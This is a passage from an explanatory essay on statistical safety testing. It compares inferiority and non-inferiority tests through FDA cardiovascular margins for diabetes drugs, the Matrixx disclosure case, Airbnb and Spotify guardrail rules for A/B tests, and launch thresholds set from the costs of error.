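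Suppose that the drug has no effect. The observed logarithm will then average zero, but in 10% of trials chance will push it more than 1.28 standard errors above zero. For the drug to pass in the other 90%, the margin must be at least 1.28 + 1.96 standard errors above zero:

ln(margin) = (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√d

Solving for d gives the number of events needed for 90% power:

d = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

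For a margin of 1.8, the logarithm is 0.588 and the trial needs 122 events. For 1.3, the logarithm is 0.262 and the trial needs 611 events, calculated from unrounded values. The table adds two other margins and converts the events into patient-years, at a rate of 3.7 events per 100 patient-years. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

| Margin | Events needed | Patient-years | Highest observed ratio that passes |
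|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 3,300 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 6,900 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 16,500 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 125,000 | 1.04 |

Companies planned their trials around these numbers. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide, aimed to rule out a ratio of 1.8 before approval, and the researchers planned to continue until they had at least 122 events.

The 90% figure applies only to a drug with no effect on the heart. With 611 events and a margin of 1.3, a drug that truly raises the rate by 10% passes about 54% of the time, and one that raises it by 20% passes about 17% of the time. A company that suspects its drug is slightly harmful therefore needs a much larger trial to have a good chance of passing. With an inferiority test, it would have a better chance with a smaller trial.

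### When the two tests disagree

Suppose a trial with equal arms records 33 events on the drug and 27 on placebo. The risk ratio is 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 2.03. The increase is not significant (p = 0.44), so the drug passes a test that looks only for a significant increase in risk. But the data are also consistent with a doubling of risk, and the drug fails the FDA's test at both 1.8 and 1.3 because the upper limit of the interval is above both margins.

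A much larger trial can produce the opposite result. With 1,070 events on the drug and 930 on placebo, the ratio is 1.15 and the interval runs from 1.05 to 1.26. The increase is significant (p = 0.002), which shows that the drug is harmful, but it still passes even the stricter margin because the upper end of the interval is below that limit.

Whether regulators should approve the second drug depends on how much it benefits patients. A 15% increase in cardiovascular events may be acceptable if the benefits are large, but there is little reason to accept it if other drugs lower blood sugar equally well without the increase. The FDA warned in its guidance that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. An estimate of 1.5 with an upper bound of 1.8 has a lower bound of 1.25, so the data would be strong evidence of harm.

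A trial with very few events will fail to meet the margin even if it finds equal risk in both arms. The FDA background paper lists 40 cardiovascular events in saxagliptin's trials before the guidance, 38 in liraglutide's and 18 in alogliptin's. Had these divided evenly between equal arms, the upper bounds on the risk ratio would have been about 1.86, 1.89 and 2.52, all above the 1.8 limit. With a ratio of exactly 1, a company needs at least 45 events to pass at 1.8 and 224 to pass at 1.3.

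### What the required trials found

The EXAMINE trial of alogliptin shows the two stages in practice. It enrolled 5,380 patients who had recently had a heart attack or been hospitalized with unstable angina, which is chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart (White, Cannon and colleagues, 2013, *Alogliptin after Acute Coronary Syndrome in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*). Such high-risk patients have many more cardiovascular events, which shortens the trial.

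The researchers planned up to four early analyses, after 80, 100, 125 and 150 events, and would have stopped the trial if none had ruled out a ratio of 1.8. Each extra analysis increases the chance that a harmful drug passes by luck, so they used stricter thresholds to keep that chance at 2.5% overall. The first analysis, at 83 events, gave an upper bound of 1.51, which was low enough for approval but not for the final margin. The staff who saw this result took no further part in the trial. At 550 events, the upper bound was 1.17.

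The final count was 305 events on alogliptin and 316 on placebo, with a hazard ratio of 0.96 and an upper bound of 1.16. White and colleagues concluded that alogliptin did not increase the rate of major cardiovascular events. The data rule out an increase of more than 16%, at least in these patients over a median of 18 months.

The bound on harm was even tighter in SAVOR-TIMI 53, a trial of saxagliptin with 16,492 patients. *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues, 2013) reported 613 events on the drug and 609 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.00 with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.12. The trial also corrected the impression from earlier, smaller trials that saxagliptin protected the heart.

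289 patients on saxagliptin went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.27 (confidence interval 1.07 to 1.51), which meant about 7 extra hospital stays per 1,000 patients over two years. The drug still passed because heart failure was not part of the main outcome. If the FDA had applied its 1.3 margin to heart failure, saxagliptin would have failed.

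Scirica and colleagues called the finding unexpected and warned that it might be a false positive, because they had tested many outcomes. A simple correction for the 11 prespecified clinical outcomes would raise the p-value from 0.007 to about 0.08. That is a reason for caution, but a p-value of 0.08 would not show that the risk was absent. EXAMINE also found an increase of similar size with alogliptin, a drug of the same class. That increase was not significant, but EXAMINE was shorter and had fewer patients, so its result supports the first finding more than it contradicts it.

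The EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial unexpectedly found that empagliflozin had a cardiovascular benefit. Zinman, Wanner and colleagues (2015), in *Empagliflozin, Cardiovascular Outcomes, and Mortality in Type 2 Diabetes*, reported a hazard ratio of 0.86 for the main outcome, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.99, which ruled out a 30% increase in risk. The benefit came mainly from a 38% lower rate of cardiovascular death. There were slightly more strokes on empagliflozin, though the FDA background paper describes this as only a hint of an increase.

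Researchers also found fewer cardiovascular events with liraglutide and semaglutide. The FDA later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for a new use, reducing cardiovascular risk, according to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals. Companies had run these trials to rule out a harm, but some trials showed a benefit that gave doctors a reason to prescribe the drug. Trials of canagliflozin, a drug similar to empagliflozin, showed an increased risk of amputation that EMPA-REG OUTCOME did not.

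By October 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the guidance, and none had shown an increase in the main cardiovascular outcome. The three drugs with a combined 96 recorded cardiovascular events before the guidance now had 3,145.

### Objections to the margin

The most common complaint was about cost. SAVOR-TIMI 53 needed 788 hospitals and clinics in 26 countries, and each new drug needed its own trial, even if similar drugs had already passed. AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018) reported that concerns about cost were likely to lead to changes, although many in the field thought the trials had transformed diabetes care.

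Delay matters too, because patients who would benefit from a new drug have to wait for it. EXAMINE began recruiting in October 2009 and ended in June 2013. If the FDA had required a bound of 1.3 before approval, a company in the same position would have waited years longer than under the two-stage rule. The looser limit for approval reduced the delay but exposed more patients to a drug whose risk was still uncertain.

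Others could reasonably object that the rule was too lenient on small increases in risk. A drug that really raised the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths by 10% would pass about half the time, although one that raised it by 30%, the rule's limit, would have only a 2.5% chance. Ruling out a 10% increase would take about 4,600 events, more than seven times as many as ruling out a 30% increase. A regulator could set a tighter margin only by accepting much larger trials and probably fewer new drugs.

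Some flaws in how a trial is run can also make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If patients stop taking the drug, for example, the two arms become more alike and a real harm becomes harder to detect. In a trial meant to show a benefit, this would count against the company. About a fifth of patients in both EXAMINE and SAVOR-TIMI 53 stopped their treatment early. Scirica and colleagues checked whether this affected the saxagliptin result by counting only events that occurred during treatment or within 30 days of the last dose. The hazard ratio rose slightly to 1.03, with an upper bound of 1.17, so saxagliptin still passed.

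Differences in other treatment can also distort the comparison. Doctors could add other diabetes drugs when a patient's blood sugar was too high, and they did so more often in the placebo arm. The trials therefore compared adding the new drug with adding more of the existing ones, which is useful to doctors but doesn't isolate the new drug's effect.

The FDA put these questions to another panel of advisers in October 2018. Ten members voted to keep requiring companies to rule out unacceptable cardiovascular risk for all new diabetes drugs, even without a warning sign, and nine voted against, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Most members wanted to replace the two-stage rule, and many supported a single bound before approval, such as 1.5. A bound of 1.5 would have required about 256 events, roughly twice as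 many as 1.8 but fewer than half as many as 1.3.

The panel also worried that the trials focused on patients at high risk of heart attacks and paid too little attention to heart failure and kidney disease. Events accumulate quickly in high-risk patients, but a drug could affect healthier patients differently. The same problem limited Virginia's study, which had data only from intersections that engineers considered suitable.

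### The change of approach in 2020

In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft has no general margin for cardiovascular risk, but recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to each drug in the final stage of trials before approval, with at least 1,500 patients taking the drug for a year and 500 for two years. It also recommends including at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease. Companies may still need to collect enough events to rule out a particular level of risk, but only if there is a specific concern.

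Under the 2008 rule, a company had to show that an increase of 30% or more was unlikely, whatever its earlier data looked like. The draft shifts the burden of proof by letting a company with no warning sign win approval without excluding any particular increase. Suppose the trials have 4,000 patient-years on the drug and as many on a comparator, with 1 event per 100 patient-years. If the 80 events split evenly, the upper bound would be about 1.55, which would have met the old condition for approval but not the final margin of 1.3.

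The FDA explained that none of the completed trials had identified an increased risk of heart attacks and related events. Those results are a good reason to assign a lower prior probability of harm to a similar new drug, which makes a large trial less valuable. The argument is weaker for a drug that works in a new way. Most of the 2018 panel thought that nobody knew why the tested drugs were safe or beneficial for the heart, so the FDA should judge each drug separately.

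The FDA withdrew the old guidance when it published the replacement. In May 2026 the replacement was still a draft, marked "Not for implementation" on the FDA website, so the agency had gone six years without final guidance on the question.

### Non-significant harm and the duty to disclose

A company may also have to disclose a possible harm long before it has enough evidence for a test like the FDA's. The US Supreme Court considered this in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx, which made the cold remedy Zicam, had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. JURIST's *Supreme Court allows suit against Zicam maker to proceed* (2011) describes how shareholders sued, alleging that Matrixx had misled them by not disclosing the reports.

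US securities law requires investors in such a case to show that the missing information was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision. Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the materiality of such reports "cannot be reduced to a bright-line rule" (quoted in the ABA Journal's *Investor Suit over Disclosure of Zicam Side Effects Gets Green Light*).

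The Court reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so investors might reasonably do the same. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Court held that judges should consider the source, content and context of the reports. A few detailed reports from specialists could matter more than many vague complaints.

Statistical significance is a particularly poor test for reports that doctors and patients send in voluntarily. A company may not know how many users had the problem and didn't report it, or how many people would have lost their sense of smell without the product, since colds can cause that too. Without a comparison group, there is no straightforward way to calculate a p-value, and a rule requiring one would have let companies stay silent about harms they had never measured.

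The ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not establish that Zicam caused the loss of smell or that Matrixx committed fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* supports the decision on disclosure but argues that courts should read the Supreme Court's remarks about causation narrowly, because those remarks blur the difference between statistical significance and proof of cause. Investors can have good reason to care about a possible harm well before anyone can prove it, and after *Matrixx* a company cannot defend its silence solely by arguing that the reports were not statistically significant.

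## Guardrail rules at Airbnb and Spotify

The FDA judged each diabetes drug mainly on one harm metric and could wait years for the data. Large software companies make launch decisions every day, use several metrics for each change, and set their own margins. Two of them, Airbnb (home rentals) and Spotify (streaming), have written rules for these decisions. Both rules have to cover what happens to a change when the test was too small to show whether it does harm.

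### Airbnb's three guardrails

Teams at Airbnb pursue different goals, such as revenue, fraud detection and customer satisfaction, so one team can improve its own metric while damaging another's. *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained*, a guide from PostHog, which sells experimentation software, describes an Airbnb team that stopped showing guests the house rules at checkout. Bookings went up, but guests' review ratings went down.

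InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes the system that Airbnb uses to find such side effects, as explained by Tatiana Xifara, a data scientist there. Staff choose an escalation threshold t for a metric, which is the percentage fall that would worry them. Call the estimated percentage change d and its standard error SE. The system flags a change that fails any of three guardrails:

| Guardrail | Flags the change if | Example with t = 0.5% |
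|---|---|---|
| Impact | d < −t | The metric appears to fall by more than 0.5% |
| Power | SE ≥ 0.8 × t | The standard error is 0.4% or more |
| Significant negative | d < −1.96 × SE | The fall is statistically significant, however small |

The 0.5% threshold is illustrative, and the last formula assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level. InfoQ gives 0.8 as an example multiplier for the power guardrail. A lower multiplier would require longer tests. The significant-negative guardrail is meant for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, where even a tiny fall is expensive.

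A flagged change goes to the affected teams and other stakeholders, who investigate and decide whether to launch it. According to InfoQ, the system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stopped about 5 of them and let the other 20 or so go ahead. PostHog puts the total number of experiments in the thousands per month. These figures don't show how many harmful changes passed without a flag, because nobody reviewed the unflagged ones.

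### What the power guardrail adds

Suppose a change really cuts a metric by 1%, twice the threshold, and the team runs a small test with a standard error of 2.5%. The significant-negative guardrail would flag the change only about 6% of the time. The impact guardrail would flag it about 58% of the time, but it would also flag 42% of changes that have no effect, so it would do little to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The power guardrail flags every test this imprecise, so a change tested on too little data goes to review instead of launching.

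The impact guardrail works much better when the standard error is just under 0.4%. It flags a true fall of 1% about 89% of the time and a harmless change about 11% of the time. It still misses a true fall of exactly 0.5% half the time, because the estimate is as likely to land above the threshold as below it.

The name "power guardrail" is somewhat misleading. InfoQ explains it as a way to run experiments long enough for significant results, but at the largest standard error it allows, a test has only about 24% power to detect a fall of t. What it does guarantee is a limit on how bad an unflagged change can plausibly be. The worst result that escapes a flag has an estimate of −t and a standard error of 0.8t, so its 95% confidence interval reaches down to

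−t − 1.96 × 0.8t ≈ −2.6t

Together, Airbnb's impact and power guardrails act like a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2.6 times the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.5%, an unflagged test has ruled out a fall of more than about 1.3%. The guardrails need only about a fifth of the users required for 80% power to detect a fall of t.

Alcain and colleagues describe teams that give up on non-inferiority tests because they need too large a sample. These teams go back to checking for significance, sometimes adding an improvised limit on the standard error. Airbnb's power guardrail seems to be a limit of this kind, and a good one, as long as nobody mistakes t for the largest harm that can get past the guardrails.

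Airbnb can also raise the threshold t for experiments that cover a smaller share of its users, so that all experiments take about the same time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users, so a test with a quarter of the users needs double the threshold. That is reasonable if the change affects a page that only a quarter of users visit, because the total loss the company risks is still smaller. If the company plans to launch the change to everyone, it is accepting twice the harm because its test was small.

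### Where Spotify's teams start

Spotify sells its experimentation platform, Confidence, to other companies, so its claims about its own results are partly advertising. But its statistical rules are public, so anyone can check the mathematics.

Inferiority tests look for evidence of harm, while non-inferiority tests look for evidence that harm is limited. Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, calls them "philosophical opposites" in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, and writes that teams commonly start with inferiority tests and that almost all have moved to non-inferiority tests within a year.

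Inferiority tests are easier because the team doesn't have to choose a margin. They also don't increase the planned sample size, which the team calculates from the improvement it hopes to detect. A team can therefore run one without checking whether the test could detect a harm.

Schultzberg's *Experiments with Smaller Samples* defends this starting point with a "ladder of risk mitigation". The lowest rung is running no experiment, followed by finding no evidence of harm, finding evidence that harm is limited, and finding evidence of an improvement. A new team that has to pick a margin it doesn't understand may give up on experiments, whereas even a weak test will catch a disaster.

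That is a fair argument for running an inferiority test rather than no test, but it doesn't support calling the result safe. Spotify's training material is inconsistent about this. *Lesson 1* says that an inferiority test can never provide evidence that a change is safe, but a few lines later it tells a team that can't prove a deterioration to "conclude that the change is safe to launch."

### The same data under both tests

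Suppose an app company runs a test with 20,000 users per arm and measures the share of users who experience a crash. The app crashes for 400 users in the control arm (2.0%) and 420 in the treatment arm (2.1%). Before the test, the company set a non-inferiority margin of 0.2 percentage points. It uses one-sided tests at the 5% level, as Schultzberg and colleagues do in their simulations. The FDA's rule uses a stricter level of 2.5%.

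The standard error of the difference is

√(0.020 × 0.980/20,000 + 0.021 × 0.979/20,000) ≈ 0.142 percentage points

In the inferiority test, the observed 0.1-point rise in crashes is 0.71 standard errors, well below the 1.645 needed for significance (p = 0.24), so the company launches.

For the non-inferiority test, the upper bound on the harm is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.142, or about 0.33 points. That is above the margin of 0.2, so the company does not launch.

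Both tests are calculated correctly from the same estimate and standard error. The data are consistent with both no harm and a rise of 0.33 percentage points, which would mean 33,000 more people with crashes among 10 million users. The tests differ only in what the company does about that uncertainty.

To have an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the non-inferiority test needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002² ≈ 60,600 users per arm

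The table gives the chance of a launch at several sample sizes, for a change that raises the crash rate by exactly 0.2 points and for one that does not affect it.

| Users per arm | Inferiority test: harmful change launches | Non-inferiority test: harmless change launches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 41% |
| 60,600 | 22% | 80% |
| 113,000 | 5% | 96% |

The opposite errors stay at 5% whatever the sample size. The inferiority test blocks 5% of harmless changes, and the non-inferiority test passes 5% of changes that do harm equal to the margin. With 20,000 users per arm, both tests are short of data. A company that uses the inferiority test will launch 60% of changes that do this much harm to users, and a company that uses the non-inferiority test will hold back 59% of the harmless changes its product teams make.

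### Spotify's launch rule

Schultzberg and colleagues set out a rule that combines all the metrics in an experiment. In its basic form, a team launches a change if and only if:

1. at least one success metric is significantly better, and
2. every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior.

The full version also requires that no metric be significantly worse and that no quality check fail. One quality check compares the number of users in each arm with the planned split, because a mismatch suggests a problem with how users were assigned.

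The platform turns the result into a recommendation, but people need not follow it. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, a post on the company's blog, Rydberg (2026) writes that guardrails are compulsory but "don't automate the decision." Rydberg first describes the 42% as the share of experiments that teams roll back after guardrails detect a regression (a worsening), but later also counts changes that simply failed to improve their target metric. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much harm the guardrails caught.

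In the paper's example, music minutes are the success metric, podcast minutes are the guardrail, and the share of users who have a crash is only a "deterioration metric", which gets an inferiority test. The team must therefore show that the change does not reduce podcast listening by more than a given margin, but it can launch without showing anything about crashes, as long as the test finds no statistically significant increase in them.

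Schultzberg and colleagues admit that this test is less rigorous. They chose it because it lets the platform monitor important metrics in every experiment without asking anyone to set a margin. A team that wants the higher standard can make crashes a guardrail, but in the paper's example crashes get the weaker test, even though they harm users.

### Why more guardrails call for more power

If an experiment tests five independent success metrics at the 5% level and the change improves none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. Because one significant improvement is enough for a launch, Spotify divides the 5% by the number of success metrics (a Bonferroni correction).

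Guardrails are different because a change must pass all of them. In a non-inferiority test, a false positive means passing a change that does unacceptable harm. Suppose a change breaches the margin on one guardrail, such as crashes. It can launch only if the crash test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding more guardrails can't raise that chance, because the change would have to pass those too. The false-positive rate therefore needs no correction for the number of guardrails.

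The false-negative rate does. In a non-inferiority test, a false negative means holding back a change that is harmless, and each extra guardrail adds a chance of one. If five guardrails are independent and each has 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them with a probability of only

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

With ten guardrails, the figure is 11%.

To correct for this, a team divides the false-negative rate it will accept by the number of guardrails. If it will accept 20% overall and has five guardrails, each gets 4%, so each test needs 96% power. If the metrics are independent, a harmless change then passes all five about 82% of the time (0.96⁵). The correction also works for correlated metrics, because the chance of at least one false negative can't exceed the sum of the separate chances (5 × 4% = 20%). If the rule also requires a success metric to improve, the team divides by six instead of five.

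Schultzberg and colleagues checked the effect on the full rule by simulating 100,000 experiments for each design, with five success metrics and five guardrails. When the change was truly good and the metrics were independent, the rule led to a launch only 26% of the time without corrections, compared with 86% with them.

In the crash example, raising power from 80% to 96% increases the required sample from 60,600 to about 113,000 users per arm. A team under time pressure may be tempted to drop a guardrail instead, and according to the paper, experimenters do hesitate to include metrics that need large samples. If they then consult those metrics informally before launching, the metrics can still block a launch, but the experimenters no longer control the error rates.

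Schultzberg (2026) returns to the argument about false positives in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*. With 2 success metrics and 10 guardrails, many analysts would divide 5% by 12 and test every metric at about 0.4%. Under Spotify's rule, they should divide by 2 and test the success metrics at 2.5%. Schultzberg applied the rule to the 1,296 most recent experiments on the platform, which typically had 2 success metrics and 4 guardrails. The rule would have led to a launch in 23.1% of comparisons between a new version and a control. Counting every metric in the correction reduced this only to 22.7%, so the choice made little practical difference at Spotify with this method.

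The paper's conclusion holds, but part of its reasoning is wrong. Schultzberg considers it correct to launch a change that really improves a success metric, even if the change passed a guardrail by mistake. But if the change has raised crashes beyond the margin, launching it is the error the guardrail was meant to prevent. The earlier paper gives a better reason for leaving guardrails out of the correction, which is that a harmful change has at most a 5% chance of passing the guardrail it breaches.

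### A check against generous margins

A team could pass almost any change by choosing a very wide margin, so Spotify's rule tests each guardrail both for non-inferiority and for deterioration, meaning a statistically significant worsening of any size. Spotify's training page *Lesson 6* includes a guardrail with a 5% margin and a confidence interval for the harm of 0.8% to 3.4%. The interval is entirely inside the margin but also entirely above zero, so the platform labels the metric "Has deteriorated" and the change fails.

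The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs had no such check, so a drug could meet the margin even if its trial showed a small but significant increase in risk, whereas Spotify's rule would block an app change with an equivalent result.

If both tests use the 5% level, together they block any change whose observed harm is more than half the margin, regardless of sample size. If d is the observed harm, SE is its standard error and M is the margin, a change passes the non-inferiority test when d + 1.645 × SE < M, and it shows no significant deterioration when d − 1.645 × SE < 0. Adding the two conditions gives 2d < M.

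In practice, Spotify uses a stricter significance level for its deterioration tests to reduce false alarms, which loosens this limit a little. With 14 of these tests, as in the paper's simulation, the limit is about 62% of the margin. If the crash rates stayed at 2.0% and 2.1%, the change would pass with roughly 109,000 to 290,000 users per arm but fail with more.

Alcain and colleagues criticise significance tests for becoming too strict when data are plentiful. With 5 million users per arm, an observed rise in crashes of 0.02 points, a tenth of the margin, would be significant in an ordinary 5% test. A company that blocked every such change would give up useful features over harms it had already decided to tolerate.

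Medical regulators in Europe take the opposite view, according to Nettiksimmons in *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, a post from the clothing company Stitch Fix. Under their guidelines, a result can be acceptable even if it is significantly worse, as long as it is entirely within the margin. If that seems wrong, they conclude that the margin was badly chosen. This is more consistent, but it depends on a regulator examining the margin before the trial. At a software company, the team that wants to launch often chooses the margin itself, so a second check makes sense, particularly if it leads to a discussion rather than an automatic veto.

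### When there is almost no data

A simple way to see where a rule places the burden of proof is to imagine applying it to a test with almost no data. If the test in the crash example had only 50 users per arm, about one user in each arm would have a crash.

Under an inferiority test, the company will launch a feature that doubles the crash rate about 98% of the time, because even if no control user had a crash, at least five treatment users would need to have one before the increase was significant. Under a non-inferiority test, the company will never launch. Even if no treatment user had a crash, the data would be consistent with a crash rate of nearly 6%, and the margin allows a rise of only 0.2 percentage points.

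The inferiority test puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm, and the non-inferiority test puts it on whoever wants to launch. With no data, neither side can meet that burden, so the launch goes ahead under the first test and is blocked under the second.

Spotify's training page lets readers try this. With no margin, an estimated harm of 3% and a sample of 200, the platform labels the guardrail "Has not deteriorated". The page explains that this is only an absence of evidence, but it also says the label means the guardrail "is holding". A product manager who sees only the label could easily take it as good news.

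Spotify's full rule requires a significant improvement, which usually stops a launch when there is no data. Teams that already intend to launch often use a rollout, which releases the change gradually while monitoring guardrails. A rollout has no success metric, so this requirement doesn't apply. If the guardrails have no margins, a rollout with almost no data gets a recommendation to go ahead.

The other gap appears when a test has plenty of data about its success metric but hardly any about a harm. For example, every user contributes data on minutes of music played, but a serious fault may affect very few of them. A change can then show a clear improvement and launch, even though the test for the fault is no more informative than one with 50 users.

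Under Airbnb's rule, a change with almost no data instead goes to human reviewers, because its standard error is far above the limit and the power guardrail flags it. The burden of proof then depends on what the reviewers do when they can't tell whether a change is harmful. They let through about four out of five flagged changes, so a flag seems to be a fairly light burden for the team, though many of those changes may have had good evidence in their favour.

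### Objections to requiring a margin

The most practical objection to non-inferiority tests is that they slow down launches. In the crash example, a team would need three times as many users as it had, or more than five times as many if crashes were one of five guardrails. Some products will never have that many users, and their teams would hold back many useful, harmless changes.

Part of the reply is that the comparison is unfair. Nettiksimmons shows that when two versions are equally good, a non-inferiority test needs the same sample as an ordinary test designed to detect a difference as large as the margin. For a margin of 0.1 on a five-point satisfaction scale, both need 2,103 users per arm for 90% power. Inferiority tests look cheaper because teams often run them without planning to detect anything. (The post also claims that a slightly worse version needs fewer users, which is a sign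 error. If the new version is really 0.01 worse, the test needs about 2,600 per arm, not 1,737.)

Teams can also use CUPED, a technique that uses data from before the experiment to remove some of the random variation in a metric. Rydberg claims that it can cut the required sample by about half. It helps less with rare harms, because a user's past behaviour usually does little to predict them. For those harms, a company may have to choose between waiting for more data and launching with a risk it can't rule out.

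Another objection is that margins are arbitrary. Nobody can derive a margin of 0.2 points from statistics, and a different team might pick 0.1 or 0.4. Schultzberg accepts that margins are hard to set but sees this as their main benefit, because to set one, a team has to say how much of one metric it would give up to improve another.

If a team doesn't choose a margin, the sample size still sets a tolerance for harm that nobody has discussed. With 20,000 users per arm, the inferiority test has 80% power only against a rise in crashes of about 0.36 percentage points or more, so it will often miss smaller increases.

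The more serious problem is that teams can loosen a margin to fit the sample. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* advises that a margin must be large enough to test with the available users and small enough to be a genuine tolerance for harm. These requirements can conflict. With 20,000 users per arm, a team that wants 80% power needs a margin of about 0.35 points. The crash data pass at that margin because the upper bound is 0.33. The company can then launch on the same data that previously ruled it out, only because it has raised the number of crashes it says it will accept.

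Spotify recommends that a company fix its margins for a whole area of its product, so that teams can't choose them after seeing the results. That prevents the worst abuse, but a company can still set a generous margin in advance because it knows its samples are small. Schultzberg replies that the deterioration check remains in place, so a team with an unreasonably large margin is no worse off than one with only an inferiority test. This is true, but the deterioration check is weakest in small samples, where teams have the strongest reason to widen the margin.

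A wide margin at least leaves a record of the increase in harm the company accepted. A reviewer can object to a rise in crashes from 2.0% to 2.35%, but has no figure to challenge if the report gives only "no significant increase". The safest practice is to set the margin based on the harm alone and, if the sample is too small, to report that the test could not meet it.

Neither kind of test accounts for harm that builds up over many launches. Spotify's *What is an Inferiority Test?* warns that hundreds of tiny regressions can add up even if no single experiment detects one. If each of 20 changes raises the crash rate by 0.05 percentage points, the rate goes from 2.0% to 3.0%. An inferiority test with 20,000 users per arm would miss each increase about 90% of the time. A larger non-inferiority test would also correctly pass most of the changes, because each increase is well within the 0.2-point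 margin. Spotify suggests tracking guardrails across experiments over time. A company could also withhold all the changes from a group of users for several months and compare their crash rate with everyone else's.

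## Setting the launch threshold from the costs of error

Spotify tests its guardrails at the 5% level, and the FDA held diabetes drugs to 2.5%. Both figures are conventions. Neither organisation calculated its figure from the harm a dangerous product would do and the benefit people would lose if it held back a safe one. Some statisticians and economists want to calculate the threshold from those two losses, so that a product that might kill people would need much stronger evidence of safety than one that might annoy them.

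The proposal is older than any of the cases so far. *Significance Test for Accident Reductions Based on Classical Statistics and Economic Consequences*, a 1967 paper about changes to highways, criticized analysts for choosing the false-alarm rate arbitrarily and ignoring misses. It proposed choosing the significance level from the costs of both errors, and provided curves showing how making one error less likely makes the other more likely. Eight years later, Virginia's researchers put prices on time and fuel but did not use them to decide how much evidence of safety the state needed.

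Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Choosing a significance level is therefore a value judgment, even for an analyst who uses 5% out of habit.

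Rudner considered the objection that scientists can report a probability and let others decide whether to act on it. He replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one, which takes another judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. This reply is weaker than his main argument, because a scientist can report a rough probability and explain how rough it is. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends a version of its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

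For launch decisions, analysts should usually report the probability of harm and let managers set the threshold. If an analyst reports an 8% chance that a feature doubles file losses, managers can decide whether that risk is tolerable, but an analyst who reports "no significant increase" has already applied a threshold for them. Reporting a probability still involves some value judgments, such as which harms to count and how large an increase to look for.

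### A limit on the probability of harm

Suppose a product is either harmful or safe. Launching a harmful product costs L, and withholding a safe one costs B, the benefit that people miss. The other two outcomes cost nothing. If p is the probability of harm after the test, launching has an expected loss of pL and withholding has an expected loss of (1 − p)B. Launching is the better choice when

pL < (1 − p)B, which is the same as p < B/(B + L)

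If launching a harmful product is as bad as withholding a safe one, the company should launch whenever harm is less likely than not. Usually the two mistakes aren't equally bad. If launching a harmful product is 50 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the company should launch only when the probability of harm is below 1/51, or about 2%.

With a 10% prior, the file-storage app's feature still had about an 8% chance of doubling the destructive error after a non-significant test with 25% power, and about a 1.2% chance after one with 90%. With L = 50B, the company should hold the feature back in the first case and launch it in the second. The break-even power is the value that brings the odds of harm down to exactly 1 to 50:

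(1/9) × (1 − power)/0.95 = 1/50

This gives 83%, which would require about 255,000 users per arm. The table shows the same calculation for other cost ratios, all with a 10% prior.

| Cost of a harmful launch (L) | Launch if the probability of harm is below | Power needed | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × B | 50% | No test needed | 0 |
| 20 × B | 4.8% | 57% | 140,000 |
| 50 × B | 2.0% | 83% | 255,000 |
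| 100 × B | 1.0% | 91% | 330,000 |
| 1,000 × B | 0.1% | 99% | 570,000 |

The number of users a test needs grows much more slowly than the severity of the harm. A harm 20 times as severe, at 1,000B instead of 50B, requires only a little more than twice as many users, so a company can plan a reasonable test without knowing L exactly.

The company can decide without an exact figure for L. For a given probability of harm p, launching is right only if L/B is less than (1 − p)/p. After the test with 25% power, the company should launch only if doubling the error would be less than about 11 times as bad as withholding a safe feature. After the test with 90% power, the limit is about 85 times. Managers who cannot agree on a price for a lost file may still agree that doubling the error is well over 11 times as bad as going without the feature.

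### Working from the counts

An analyst who has the counts can estimate the probability that harm increased by any given amount. Suppose another test with arms of equal size ends with 5 harms in the control arm and 8 in the treatment arm. The two-sided p-value is 0.58, so most analysts would report no difference.

If the feature has no effect, each harm is equally likely to occur in either arm, so treatment's expected share of the harms is 50%. If the feature raises the rate by half, the expected share is 60% (1.5 out of 2.5), and if it doubles the rate, 67%. A uniform prior treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. Combining this prior with the counts of 8 harms in treatment and 5 in control gives a beta distribution with parameters 8 + 1 and 5 + 1, which most statistical software can calculate.

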